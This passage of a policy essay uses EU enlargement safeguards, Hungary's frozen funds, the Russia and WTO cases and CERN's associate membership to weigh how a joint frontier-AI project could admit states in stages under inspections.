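where P is what a penalty would cost the government, s is how much complying lowers the chance of suffering it, and C is still the adoption cost. Suppose losing its vote would cost a government 80, but the other members are so unlikely to agree on this that complying lowers the chance by only 0.01. The threat is worth 0.8. A court fine that costs 5 is worth 3 if complying lowers the chance of it by 0.6. If the adoption cost is 2, the fine changes the government's behaviour and the threat to its vote does not.

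### Transitional periods

A transitional period postpones a right or a duty for a fixed time. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026) gives examples that helped new members, such as extra time for some large Polish plants to meet environmental rules and for Romania and Croatia to treat their waste water. It thinks new members have every interest in requesting such delays, and accepting others in return, because this lets them join sooner.

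The best-known delay worked the other way. In 2004 the existing members could restrict workers from eight of the ten new states (all but Cyprus and Malta) in three phases:

- for two years, each member could apply its own national rules;
- it could continue for another three years if it notified the Commission;
- it could add a final two years only if its labour market faced serious disturbances or the threat of them.

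Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets immediately, and most of the others did so between 2006 and 2009. Germany and Austria kept their restrictions for the full seven years.

The restrictions protected German and Austrian workers who feared competition, and politicians who needed their votes. For Polish and Slovak workers, they postponed one of the main benefits of membership. More migrants probably also went to Britain because of the restrictions. The British government had published a forecast of 5,000 to 13,000 net arrivals a year, but by mid-2006 about 427,000 people from the eight countries had registered to work there, though many did not stay.

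Such a delay can make enlargement acceptable to voters, but it does nothing to hold a new member to its promises, because it does not depend on how the country behaves.

### Safeguard clauses

The accession treaties of 2003, 2005 and 2011 each had three safeguard clauses, two of which depended on the new member's behaviour. Those two let the Commission act if the member broke its commitments on the internal market or on cooperation in justice. The third, the economic clause, was for old or new members whose industries or regions had trouble adjusting. CEP points out that the Commission could act without a vote in the Council, and that its measures could last until the country had solved the problem. But it had to start within three years of accession, and the treaties never specified the penalties, which CEP thinks made the clauses less of a deterrent.

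The Commission has rarely needed these powers. It used the internal-market clause in December 2006, days before Bulgaria joined, because Bulgaria was not properly enforcing aviation safety rules. Other members did not have to recognise Bulgarian certificates of airworthiness automatically until the Commission lifted the measure in 2008.

The EU came close to using the justice clause in 2013. Three days before Croatia joined, its parliament exempted crimes committed before August 2002 from the European arrest warrant, under which members surrender suspects to one another. The exemption protected Josip Perković, a former Yugoslav intelligence officer whom Germany wanted over a 1983 murder. In September the Commission began the procedure for sanctions. Croatia soon agreed to change the law, with effect from 1 January 2014, and extradited Perković that month.

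Croatia's retreat is good evidence that a safeguard clause can work as a threat. But it was an easy case, because parliament could fix the problem by amending one law. A government that gradually fills the courts with its supporters may not do anything so obvious during the three years in which the clause can be invoked.

### Bulgaria and Romania

Bulgaria and Romania signed their accession treaty in April 2005, when both still had serious problems with corruption and weak courts. The treaty let the EU postpone either country's entry by one year, from January 2007 to January 2008, if it was clearly unprepared. Postponement generally required unanimity, according to Antena 3's *Prima țară care ar putea fi supusă unei perioade de probă*, but a qualified majority was enough for certain failings by Romania. In September 2006 the Commission listed remaining problems in both countries but recommended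 that they join on time. Postponement was a weak threat because a country that did nothing would still have joined a year later.

The Commission set up the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism to monitor Romania and Bulgaria after they joined the EU in 2007. It gave Romania four benchmarks and Bulgaria six, on judicial reform, corruption and, for Bulgaria, organised crime, and reported regularly on each country's progress. The mechanism had no penalties of its own. In theory the Commission could respond to failure with the safeguard clauses in the accession treaty, but these expired at the end of 2009, and the reports continued for more than a decade after that.

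#### Money and Schengen

The EU also applied pressure by withholding aid. In 2008 the Commission froze several hundred million euros of aid to Bulgaria because of fraud and mismanagement, and that November Bulgaria permanently lost €220 million. The Commission acted under its ordinary rules for managing aid, so the penalty concerned how Bulgaria handled EU money more than how its courts worked.

Some member states also linked the reports to entry into the Schengen area, whose members do not normally check travellers at their shared borders. By 2011 Bulgaria and Romania had met the technical conditions for joining, but the Netherlands and Finland blocked them, citing corruption and the Commission's reports. Schengen entry thus became a reward for meeting the benchmarks, although the Schengen rules did not include them. In December 2022 Austria blocked both countries over migration, after the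 Commission had concluded that they had made enough progress under the mechanism.

The Commission formally closed the mechanism in September 2023, according to Mediafax's *Zece ani de probă*. Checks on travellers ended at air and sea borders in March 2024 and at land borders in January 2025.

#### Did the monitoring work?

In a 2020 article comparing anti-corruption policy in Bulgaria and Romania, Corina Lacatus and Ulrich Sedelmeier concluded that monitoring can make some difference even without penalties, and that it made more difference in Romania. Romania had a strong anti-corruption prosecution service, which secured convictions of senior politicians, including a former prime minister. When the government tried to decriminalise some abuses of office by decree in early 2017, hundreds of thousands of people protested, and the government withdrew the decree.

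Börzel and Schimmelfennig found that Romania and Bulgaria still trailed the other new members in the quality of their administration, and that their reforms had slowed or perhaps reversed after they joined the EU in 2007. The data end in 2014, so they don't cover Romania's later conflicts over its prosecutors. The European Commission's monitoring reports probably helped people who were already fighting corruption, but could do little where those people were weak.

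### Market rules and democracy

New members generally kept complying with the EU's single market rules after they joined. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected them to start breaking EU rules, since governments that had complied in order to join would no longer have that reason. They counted the formal warnings that the Commission sends a member before taking it to court. Between 2008 and 2015, most new members received fewer than most old ones, with Poland the main exception.

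The studies that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier cite found no general sign that new members applied EU directives less well than older members did. This suggests that new members didn't just pass the right laws and then ignore them.

Democracy developed differently. In Hungary, Orbán returned to power in 2010 with a two-thirds majority, replaced the constitution and increased his control over the media and the courts. Poland's Law and Justice party took over the constitutional court after 2015 and set up a system for disciplining judges. Most other new members avoided anything this serious, but Börzel and Schimmelfennig found that membership tended to have a negative effect on democracy and governance compared with candidacy.

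#### The penalties in each field

If a member breaks single-market law, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Neither step requires a vote among the members.

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the members suspend a state's rights, including its vote, for breaching democratic values, but only if all the other members first agree that the breach is serious and persistent. The Commission began the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament did so against Hungary in 2018. Each government promised to protect the other, so the threat was almost worthless, however severe the penalty. Complying would also have weakened both governments' hold on power, so they had much more reason to resist than they would with, say, a rule on product labels.

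One Hungarian dispute involved both employment law and the independence of the courts. Orbán's government lowered the retirement age for judges and forced many of them out. This broke EU law on age discrimination, so the Commission could take Hungary to court, and it won in 2012. The government changed the law but, as Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report, compensated judges instead of reinstating them. The EU had enforced its employment law without restoring the courts' independence.

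The difference in penalties explains why new members complied with market law better than with democratic standards, but not why they complied with market law better than the old members, which face the same fines. Preparation for accession may have helped. According to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, countries that had built specialised offices for applying EU law before joining complied better afterwards, even if the rest of their administration was weak.

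The Court has since fined a member state over judicial independence too. In October 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended its disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland abolished the chamber the next year but gave much of its work to a new body. Wider changes to restore judicial independence came only after the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023.

### Withholding money from Hungary

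In 2020 the EU adopted a rule that made it easier to punish a member government that breaches the rule of law. If the breach threatens the EU's budget, the Council can suspend payments by qualified majority, so one friendly government can no longer block the suspension. Hungary and Poland challenged the rule in court and lost in February 2022.

In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion in EU funds for Hungary because of corruption and problems with public procurement. The Commission also withheld larger sums under other rules, which made regional and pandemic recovery funds depend on independent courts and other conditions.

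Orbán's government created an anti-corruption authority and, in 2023, gave the judges' council more power. The Commission then released about €10.2 billion, saying Hungary had met the conditions on its courts. It did so one day before the December 2023 summit at which Orbán left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release.

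Hungary's government made few changes that might have threatened its power. In the same month, its majority in parliament created an office to investigate foreign influence, and critics feared the government would use the office against journalists and campaigners. Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion in EU funds at the end of 2024 and a similar amount a year later because it had still not met the conditions. If Orbán preferred to lose this money, he evidently thought complying would hurt him more.

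As in Slovakia in 1998, outside pressure probably had more effect on who governed Hungary than on how the sitting government behaved. The frozen EU money may have influenced voters. Before the April 2026 election, Magyar promised to get it released and to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. But Hungary also had a stagnant economy and several domestic scandals, so EU pressure is unlikely to have been the main cause of Orbán's defeat.

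### The proposal for a 15-year probation

Kos has said the lesson of 2004 is that safeguards must still work "5, 10, 20 years down the line" (European Western Balkans, *Safeguards against backsliding*, 2026). On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed stronger safeguards for future accession treaties. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission proposes suspending voting rights of prospective EU members*, the EU could use the existing economic, internal-market and justice clauses for much longer. A new member could also promise, for a limited period, not to block later candidates over bilateral disputes.

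The most controversial part is an "institutional safeguard" that would cover a new member's first 15 years in the EU. The EU could act if the member seriously breached the EU's basic values or the principle of sincere cooperation, which obliges members to help the EU carry out its tasks. Mondaq reports that the EU could suspend the member's budget funds and voting rights without the unanimity that Article 7 requires.

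Under the Commission's draft, a penalty the Commission proposed would take effect within two weeks unless a qualified majority of member states rejected or amended it. If Montenegro could not vote on its own case, at least 15 of the other 27 members, with 65 per cent of the population, would have to oppose the penalty to stop it. Germany, France, the Netherlands and one other state could therefore ensure that the penalty took effect even if the other 23 opposed it.

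The Irish presidency of the Council proposed an ordinary qualified majority in favour as a compromise. It also suggested ten years instead of 15, with a possible five-year extension. Calea Europeană's *Președinția irlandeză a Consiliului UE propune reducerea la zece ani* reports wide support for the shorter period, although some governments wanted 15 years and others thought suspending a vote should require unanimity. In late November the Commission accepted the ten years but kept its own voting rule, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană vrea să monitorizeze Muntenegru încă 10 ani după ce aderă*. It also added monitoring after accession, which Germany, France and the Netherlands had requested.

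The choice between ten and 15 years makes a considerable difference, judging by earlier cases.

| Country | Joined | Later problem | Full years after joining | Within 10 years? | Within 15 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2004 | Orbán returns to power in 2010 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Poland | 2004 | Law and Justice takes office in 2015 | 11 | No | Yes |
| Bulgaria | 2007 | Blocks North Macedonia's talks in 2020 | 13 | No | Yes |
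| Croatia | 2013 | Presents its demands on Montenegro in 2026 | 13 | No | Yes |

All four problems came after the old three-year clauses had expired. A ten-year period would have covered only Hungary, and only until 2014. The option to extend the period might not help much with a country that behaves well at first. According to Таралеж, the Irish plan would allow the clauses on particular sectors to be extended only if the EU had already taken corrective measures in the first nine years.

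### Would newcomers be second-class members?

*EU hopefuls fear new safeguard plans could create second-class members* (Euronews, 2026) reports that candidate countries fear second-class membership and think others could use the safeguards to pressure them politically. If Montenegro and an older member undermined their courts in the same way, a qualified majority might be enough to suspend Montenegro's vote, but a single ally could block the suspension of the older member's vote.

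The legal scholar Luke Dimitrios Spieker objects to this inequality in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union* (2026). He describes the clause as a version of Article 7 for latecomers "at a discount", with a broader scope and much lower thresholds. He argues that it violates the equality of member states and the equality of EU citizens that underlies it. He also doubts that the clause still counts as an "adjustment" to the treaties, the only kind of change an accession treaty may make to them.

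Kos replied, in remarks Eunews reported before the October proposals, that new members would not notice the guarantees as long as they fulfilled their responsibilities. This is a fair answer where the responsibilities are clear, as they were over the arrest warrant in Croatia. It is less convincing for "sincere cooperation", which several governments consider hard to judge objectively. A new member that uses its veto lawfully but often might reasonably worry that the others will call this a breach.

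CEP defends temporary differences between members by citing earlier ones. The EU restricted workers from new member states for up to seven years, and Croatia accepted a ban of at least ten years on new rescue aid for its privatised shipyards. But those limits concerned markets and subsidies, whereas taking away a country's vote would affect its say over every law the Council passes.

A more persuasive defence is that some governments might refuse to admit anyone without the clause. A candidate that accepted it would gain a vote it might later lose, which is more than it would have outside. In the original inequality, membership would be worth somewhat less but be more likely. The candidates' consent means little, however, because they cannot negotiate. According to Vesti.bg's *ЕС затяга правилата за новите членки*, Montenegro must accept the safeguards as offered or give up on membership,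 and it learned of them after more than a decade of preparation.

The EU could avoid this inequality between new and existing members by strengthening the rules for everyone. The Group of Twelve (2023), experts whom France and Germany asked about reform, recommended stricter conditions on EU money and a revision of Article 7. But every existing member would have to ratify a change to Article 7, including any government that expected to need the protection of the current version. Existing members can make newcomers accept stricter rules because newcomers still have something to gain from their consent.

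## Can conditions work on a power as large as the club?

Montenegro needs the EU far more than the EU needs it, so it has little choice but to accept a probation that existing members would refuse for themselves. Almost every government that has sought to join has been in a similar position. A joint AI project would also have to deal with the United States and China, and neither needs the other's permission to build advanced AI.

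### Unequal need

Moravcsik and Vachudova (2003), in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, describe the relationship between the EU and its applicants as asymmetrical interdependence. Existing members supported the 2004 enlargement because they expected economic and geopolitical benefits, but the applicants had much more at stake, especially if they stayed out while their neighbours joined. The applicants therefore made most of the concessions, such as accepting lower farm payments and restrictions on their workers.

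The ten countries that joined in 2004 had about 74 million people, roughly a fifth as many as the 15 existing members. Their combined economy was only about 5 per cent as large. About two-thirds of their exports went to the existing members, while they bought about an eighth of what those members sold outside the EU. (They already had largely tariff-free trade with the EU in industrial goods, so a failed application would not have closed the market to them.)

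In the inequality used earlier for the external incentives model, V depends on what a state could achieve without joining. Suppose membership is worth 100 to each of two states. The first has an alternative worth 20, so it gains 80 by joining. The second has an alternative worth 80, so it gains only 20. If entry is two years away and complying raises the chance of it by 0.7, complying is worth about 45 to the first state and 11 to the second. The club may also need the second state enough to admit it even if it doesn't comply. If complying then raises that state's chance of entry by only 0.3, complying is worth about 5 to it.

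### Britain joined and then reopened the terms

Britain first applied to join the European Economic Community in 1961. France's president, Charles de Gaulle, vetoed its entry in January 1963 and again in November 1967. He thought Britain was too close to the United States and would change the community's character, and no list of reforms could have answered that objection. Britain joined in January 1973, after de Gaulle had left office.

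When Britain opened accession talks in 1970, its economy was about a fifth as large as those of the European Community's six founders combined, but it still had to accept their rules. The founders had agreed a new system for financing the budget that April. They settled the principle of shared access to fishing waters on 30 June, the day the talks with Britain and three other applicants opened. Under the budget system, Britain would pay in much more than it received because it imported a lot of food from outside Europe and had a small farming sector.

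A new British government reopened the terms of membership in 1974 and put the result to a referendum the following year, when 67 per cent voted to stay. Britain won a larger change in 1984, when the community was running out of money and needed every member's consent to raise more. Margaret Thatcher withheld Britain's consent until the others agreed to refund about two-thirds of its net contribution. Britain later stayed out of the euro and the Schengen area, and it left the EU in January 2020.

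Britain could not change the rules as an applicant, but once it joined it had a veto and paid a large share of the budget. A large state that needs the club more than the club needs it may therefore accept conditions in order to join, but that need may not keep it to them afterwards. If Britain applied again, it would have no right to its old refund or exemptions, and its size alone would probably not get them back, since it sells about 40 per cent of its exports to the EU.

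### Russia asked to be an equal

Russia declined to join the European Neighbourhood Policy because it did not want to be one of many neighbours whose reforms the Commission would assess. It asked for a partnership of equals instead. In May 2003 the EU and Russia agreed to create four "common spaces", covering the economy; freedom, security and justice; external security; and research, education and culture. Two years later they adopted a road map for each, with many shared aims but no benchmarks that Russia had to meet to earn a reward.

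The practical results were modest. The two sides eased visa rules for some travellers, Russia agreed to take back irregular migrants, and universities and researchers cooperated. Talks on a new treaty began in 2008, but the EU suspended them in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea.

The EU's policy of setting conditions for Russia had been unsuccessful before the common spaces replaced it. The earlier partnership agreement with Russia had a clause on democracy, but Schimmelfennig found that Russia's Freedom House rating worsened from 3.5 while the agreement was being negotiated to 5.5 in 2004.

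Russia's economy in 2004 was about 5 per cent the size of the EU's, similar to the ten new members' economies combined. The EU accounted for about half of Russia's trade. Economic size therefore cannot explain why conditions failed with Russia. Russia also had nuclear weapons and supplied around 40 per cent of the EU's imported gas, so the EU needed it more than the trade figures suggest. Vladimir Putin stood to lose power at home if he met democratic conditions, but so did the president of Belarus, a much smaller country. Russia's case is better evidence that a partnership of equals can leave both sides with few real obligations.

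### Middle powers and their alternatives

Most states could not train a leading AI model alone, so conditions could work on them as they have on EU candidates. A project that controlled the best models could offer access in return for inspections and limits on training, much as the EU offers access to its market in return for adopting the acquis, its body of law.

Some middle powers would have a stronger position because the project needs them. The Netherlands has only about 18 million people, but its company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought suggests that such countries could form a coalition and then bargain with the United States. They could threaten to withhold chips or equipment, stop their citizens from working on American projects, or build a rival. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks they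 might not need to be very credible, since its plan asks little of the United States and leaves it with a majority of the votes. The United States would therefore hardly be in the position of a candidate for membership.

States that dislike a project's conditions can also look elsewhere. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and hosts in Shanghai, is open to any sovereign state. The first 29 signatories of its founding agreement included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), but no EU or G7 country (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*). Others, including Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November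 WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported.

The study of *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* compared 15 international AI bodies and agreements. It found that no existing organisation combined membership open to any state, no test of political values and a focus on development. It also scored WAICO one out of five for basic machinery such as a budget and voting rules, though this was in June, before the founding agreement.

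WAICO does not yet offer what a frontier AI project would. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says its tasks include exchanging technology and experience, aligning national strategies and running joint research. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and AI models at WAICO's first summit in November. If China supplied these on a large scale, a US-led project could not demand as much from the states it wanted to admit. At present, a state can join WAICO and still seek a place in a stricter project.

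Like EuroHPC, WAICO is easy to join and so has little influence over how its members govern themselves. That could change if it starts providing benefits it can withdraw.

### What China or the United States would gain by joining

Forethought wants China to join its project, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make this more likely. But it leaves China out too, because it presumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. If China joined later, it would hold less than a quarter of the votes, even if it bought all the equity set aside for newcomers and received its share of the equity for countries in good standing. The most important decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so China could not block them alone.

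In return, China would have to stop training frontier models outside the project. It would gain income, access to AI and the members' promise to respect its sovereignty. But its main rival would control most decisions, and China would have given up the systems it might need if that rival broke the promise. Few governments with a reasonable alternative would accept this.

China has one, although its quality is uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that China has about a fifth as much AI computing capacity as the United States. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thinks China is probably many years behind, but he was defending American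 export controls and so had an interest in saying this.

China can retaliate too. It dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers need, and could restore controls on rare earths or let its ban on exporting gallium and germanium to the United States take effect again. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that renewed rare earth controls would wreck China's trade truce with the United States. The EU faced no comparable risk to its supplies when it gave Slovakia a bad report.

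The United States would have even less reason to accept Chinese conditions. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the US to join WAICO in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Joining would require few changes, but it would lend American prestige to an organisation that competes with Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI and chip supply chains. If the US joined a Chinese-led project that limited American training runs, it would have to accept restrictions on how it used its computing power, even though it has far more than China.

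### Would either accept a rival as its inspector?

Chatham House thinks binding agreements are politically untenable for China and the United States at present. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods, while the United States sees no reason to constrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. An EU candidate that gets a bad assessment loses time and money. A state that admits AI inspectors from a rival also faces the risk that they could learn something that helps the rival get ahead.

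Rivals have accepted inspection before, when it applied to both. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the weapons being destroyed. But each side could count missiles without learning how to build better ones, and it may be harder to limit what inspectors learn from an AI project.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors as institutions designed for rivals as well as friends. The treaty is a less encouraging precedent for China and the United States, because it requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections but exempts the five powers that already had them, including these two. Ryan acknowledges that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. He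 concludes that governments should start designing AI verification early.

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, and their presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should not be able to launch major military operations without human involvement, but he described no way for either side to check that the other was complying. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping also called for coordination on safety risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology.

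This military understanding is a promise between equals, and neither country had to qualify for it. Yet three days before the meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Equal founders or a strong coalition?

One view is that a project cannot bind a peer through conditional entry, so its founders would have to negotiate the terms with China and the United States as equals. Ryan makes part of this case, arguing that verification requires access to the places where the risks arise and that states are more likely to respect rules they helped to write. Britain's experience supports the second point, since it spent decades as a member trying to change arrangements that others had made before it joined. The EU's common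 spaces with Russia suggest, however, that equals may agree only on commitments that demand little of them.

The opposing view is that a coalition with enough of the world's chips and talent can set terms even for a large power. Ryan attributes a version of this view to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who proposes that democracies share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, with universal participation to come later.

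The best precedent for this view is China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. China negotiated for 15 years and accepted stricter terms than most members did, including regular reviews of its compliance and special safeguards against its exports. A large, proud and undemocratic state let its trading rivals assess it. But China had a much smaller economy then and badly wanted secure access to those rivals' markets.

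| State or group | Compared with | Approximate relative size of economy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten entrants of 2004, together | The 15 existing EU members | 5% |
| Russia in 2004 | The enlarged EU | 5% |
| China in 2001 | United States | 13% |
| Britain in 1973 | The six founders | 20% |
| China in 2025 | United States | Nearly two-thirds |

The WTO could also offer China access to foreign markets, which China could not create for itself. But denying China chips gives it a reason to make its own, so a coalition that withholds them may lose leverage each year it does so. American trade officials later concluded that the terms on which China joined the WTO in 2001 had failed to make it an open market economy, which suggests that even a successful bargain at entry may not last.

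On present evidence, the first view is more convincing for China and the United States, and the second for most other states. This could change if export controls left Chinese developers steadily further behind and China began to offer changes in its own AI policy in return for access to chips. The coalition would then have the kind of leverage the EU has had. Weak Chinese demand for the H200 is evidence against this, though China might respond differently to an offer of the best chips.

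Whether China accepts inspections would be a better test. If it admitted foreign inspectors to its training sites without inspecting American ones in return, that would be strong evidence that a coalition can set terms for a peer. If it agreed only to mutual inspections, that would favour negotiation between equals. If it refused both, even when mutual inspection was technically safe, that would count against either kind of project.

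## What would staged accession to an AI project look like?

Conditional entry is most likely to work on mid-sized states, which would need a joint AI project more than China or the United States would. The procedure below is for one such state, which has several large data centres and good universities but no company that trains the most advanced models. The procedure is an illustration, and no government or research group has proposed it. It assumes the project has about a dozen members, its own staff, and inspectors who do not answer to any one government.

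### A ladder with four steps

| Step | Condition | Who checks | Reward | Who decides | What the project can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | The state declares its large data centres and any company that trains large models | The project's staff | A seat without a vote; paid use of the safer hosted models | A majority of members | Everything |
| Candidate | A law requires a permit for training runs above the project's limit, and a regulator can enforce it | The inspectors | A fixed amount of computing time; stronger hosted models; money for the regulator | Two-thirds of members | Computing time, model access and unpaid money |
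| Partial participant | The regulator has enforced the law for a year, and the state has passed surprise inspections | The inspectors, with permanent access to large data centres | Votes on the budget and on uses of the models; contracts; a share of income; places for researchers on safety work | Two-thirds of members | Everything except what the researchers have learned |
| Full member | Two more years without a serious breach, and security that can resist another state's spies | The inspectors, with security experts from several members | All votes; the training methods; part of the key to the encrypted weights | All members | Votes, income, computing time and the key, but not the methods |

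A hosted model runs on the project's own computers, and users send it requests over a network without holding a copy. A state that met each condition promptly would become an observer within three months, a candidate after one year, a partial participant after two and a full member after four.

The project's staff could check an observer's declaration mostly from outside the country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development and describes how its members could find the world's AI chips. Members would compare chip makers' sales records with electricity use and satellite images. A site with more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips is usually large enough to see from above. But the treaty covers any cluster of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025,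 and a cluster that small would be much harder to find. An easy first step should therefore cover only the large sites.

The next two steps separate passing a law from applying it, as the EU's visa plan for Moldova did. The inspectors should have no other dealings with the applicant, unlike the prosecutor who judged Croatia's cooperation while also seeking convictions.

The ladder requires every member's agreement only for the last step, whereas EU members can veto almost every step of accession. In the last step, the project hands over things it cannot get back, so each member has a good reason to want a veto. If one member blocked a state at that step, the state would remain a partial participant and keep its votes, income and computing time.

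Inspectors could cut off a state's computing time and model access for 30 days on their own authority. Two-thirds of the other members would have to agree to extend the suspension or take away the state's votes. These powers would apply to founders as well as newcomers and, unlike the EU's safeguard clauses, would not lapse after three years.

The security condition may be the hardest to apply fairly. RAND, an American research organisation, grades AI security on five levels, and only the top two protect against a determined state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) said that no company had yet reached the third. If the founders still fall short when they impose this condition, applicants will have the same complaint about double standards that EU candidates have.

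### What the project can take back

| Reward | Can the project take it back? | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Yes, almost immediately | Its results, and any model it has downloaded |
| Access to a hosted model | Yes, almost immediately | The answers it has received |
| Votes, contracts and income | Yes, after a decision | Money already paid |
| Advanced chips | Only with the state's help or a built-in lock | Chips that slowly wear out and become outdated |
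| Copied model weights | No | A working model |
| Trade secrets | No | The methods |
| Trained staff | No | Their skills |

Even with hosted access, a state could save a model's answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation. But if its access were withdrawn, the state would lose the original model and every later version.

Trade secrets matter more in AI than in many other industries. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI companies rely on them far more than on patents, because a patent would reveal how their systems work. A patent holder can ask a court to stop a former partner from using an invention, but no court order can remove what a government's researchers have learned about training a model.

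If a state leaves the project with copied weights, a model that can help someone design a weapon can still do so, even though the weights lose some of their commercial value as better models appear.

Belfield discusses two ways for an allied project to share its models. The project could host them centrally, or it could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which could adapt them and run them closer to their users. He compares the second option to an enrichment plant that supplies uranium to power stations under inspection. This comparison is too reassuring, because inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but someone can copy model weights and leave the original unchanged.

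#### Why this reverses the EU's problem

In the earlier example, a government was two years from EU entry and membership was worth 100. Giving it 30 of that in advance cut the value of complying from about 57 to 40, unless the EU could credibly threaten to take the 30 back.

Suppose an AI project has given a state computing time and hosted models worth 30, and refusing a reform raises the chance of losing them by 0.9. Complying then avoids an expected loss of 27, which brings the total value of complying to about 67. The early benefits make the government more willing to comply because the project can easily switch them off.

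The difficulty is enforcing the rules after a member has fully joined. The EU can still fine a full member or withhold its funds, but an AI project can't withhold weights and methods it has already handed over. For example, if membership is worth 100 to a member and the weights and methods account for 60 of that, the project can threaten to withhold only the other 40. If complying lowers the chance of losing that 40 by 0.6, complying is worth 24 (0.6 × 40). If the project had kept everything on its own computers, it could threaten to withhold the full 100, and complying would be worth 60. A member that would lose 30 by obeying a new safety rule would therefore obey it only if the project had kept the weights and methods.

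An AI project can therefore be more generous than the EU at the start, but should be much slower to hand over the last rewards. It might never hand over complete weights. In the ladder, even a full member gets only part of a key, much as in Forethought's plan, and cannot unlock the weights alone.

Many governments, however, want a joint project because they don't want to depend on an AI system that someone else can switch off. The power to cut a member off at any moment makes the project's threats credible, but it also makes its promise of secure access less credible. The ladder's two-thirds rule would partly address this, as would spreading the data centres over several countries. Forethought would put half of them outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches. That would protect the founders from one another, but a state that joined later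 would still depend on them.

### How CERN and the European Space Agency do it

CERN, the particle physics laboratory, already admits states in stages. In 2010 it opened membership to states anywhere in the world and required applicants to become associate members first (CERN Courier, 2010). Israel, Romania, Serbia and Estonia had completed the process by May 2025 (Warakaulle, *Geographical enlargement*, 2025).

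A CERN associate on its way to membership normally spends two to five years at that stage, while an ordinary associate can remain one indefinitely. Both attend meetings of CERN's governing council, except closed sessions, but neither can vote. Ordinary associates pay at least 10 per cent of what they would owe as members. Those on their way to membership start at 25 per cent or more and pay more over time. In return, associates' companies can bid for CERN contracts and their citizens can apply for temporary jobs there (Control Design, *Ireland becomes associate member state of CERN*).

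Slovenia applied to join CERN in 2009. CERN's *Council Resolution for the Admission of the Republic of Slovenia* (2024) records that the council found it qualified in December 2010, but Slovenia and CERN did not sign an association agreement until December 2016. A task force checked Slovenia again in 2024, and all the members had to approve its admission. Slovenia also agreed to contribute about 4.1 million Swiss francs towards what CERN had already built, a fifth of it in the form of work on control software. By then it was paying 70 per cent of the full fee without a vote, according to STA's *Slovenia to become full member of CERN in second half of 2025*.

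Cyprus also applied to CERN in 2009, and in 2016 it became an associate on the way to membership. A task force that visited in 2022 found that Cyprus met its obligations, but that its community of physicists was too small and needed more money. In 2023 CERN decided that states on the way to membership could become ordinary associates instead if they agreed, and Cyprus asked to do so the following year (CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025)). Cyprus kept a useful relationship with CERN, and nobody had to declare its application a failure. Turkey has no such way out of its EU candidacy. An AI project could offer one by letting a partial participant keep that status for as long as it followed the rules.

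The European Space Agency (ESA) limits access by programme. Associate members can join its optional programmes, in areas such as satellite navigation and Earth observation, on the same terms as full members, but ESA's *Programme for Associate Member States* excludes them from the science programme and from basic technology development. An AI project could similarly let a state join its work on medicine or weather forecasting long before sharing its training methods with that state.

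ESA's *General overview* names twelve countries that entered the agency's preparatory plan. Ten have since advanced, six to full membership and four to associate membership, judging by the list in ESA's *Cyprus becomes Associate Member of the European Space Agency*.

These records suggest that staged entry can work as a procedure, but they are weak evidence that it changes how governments behave, because neither body requires much that a government would resist. Cyprus had to find more money for physics, but it did not have to restrict any company. Neither case shows what happens when a state leaves with dangerous knowledge. When CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, Russia lost its seat at meetings, but Russian physicists kept what they had learned there.

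### Sixteen years is too long

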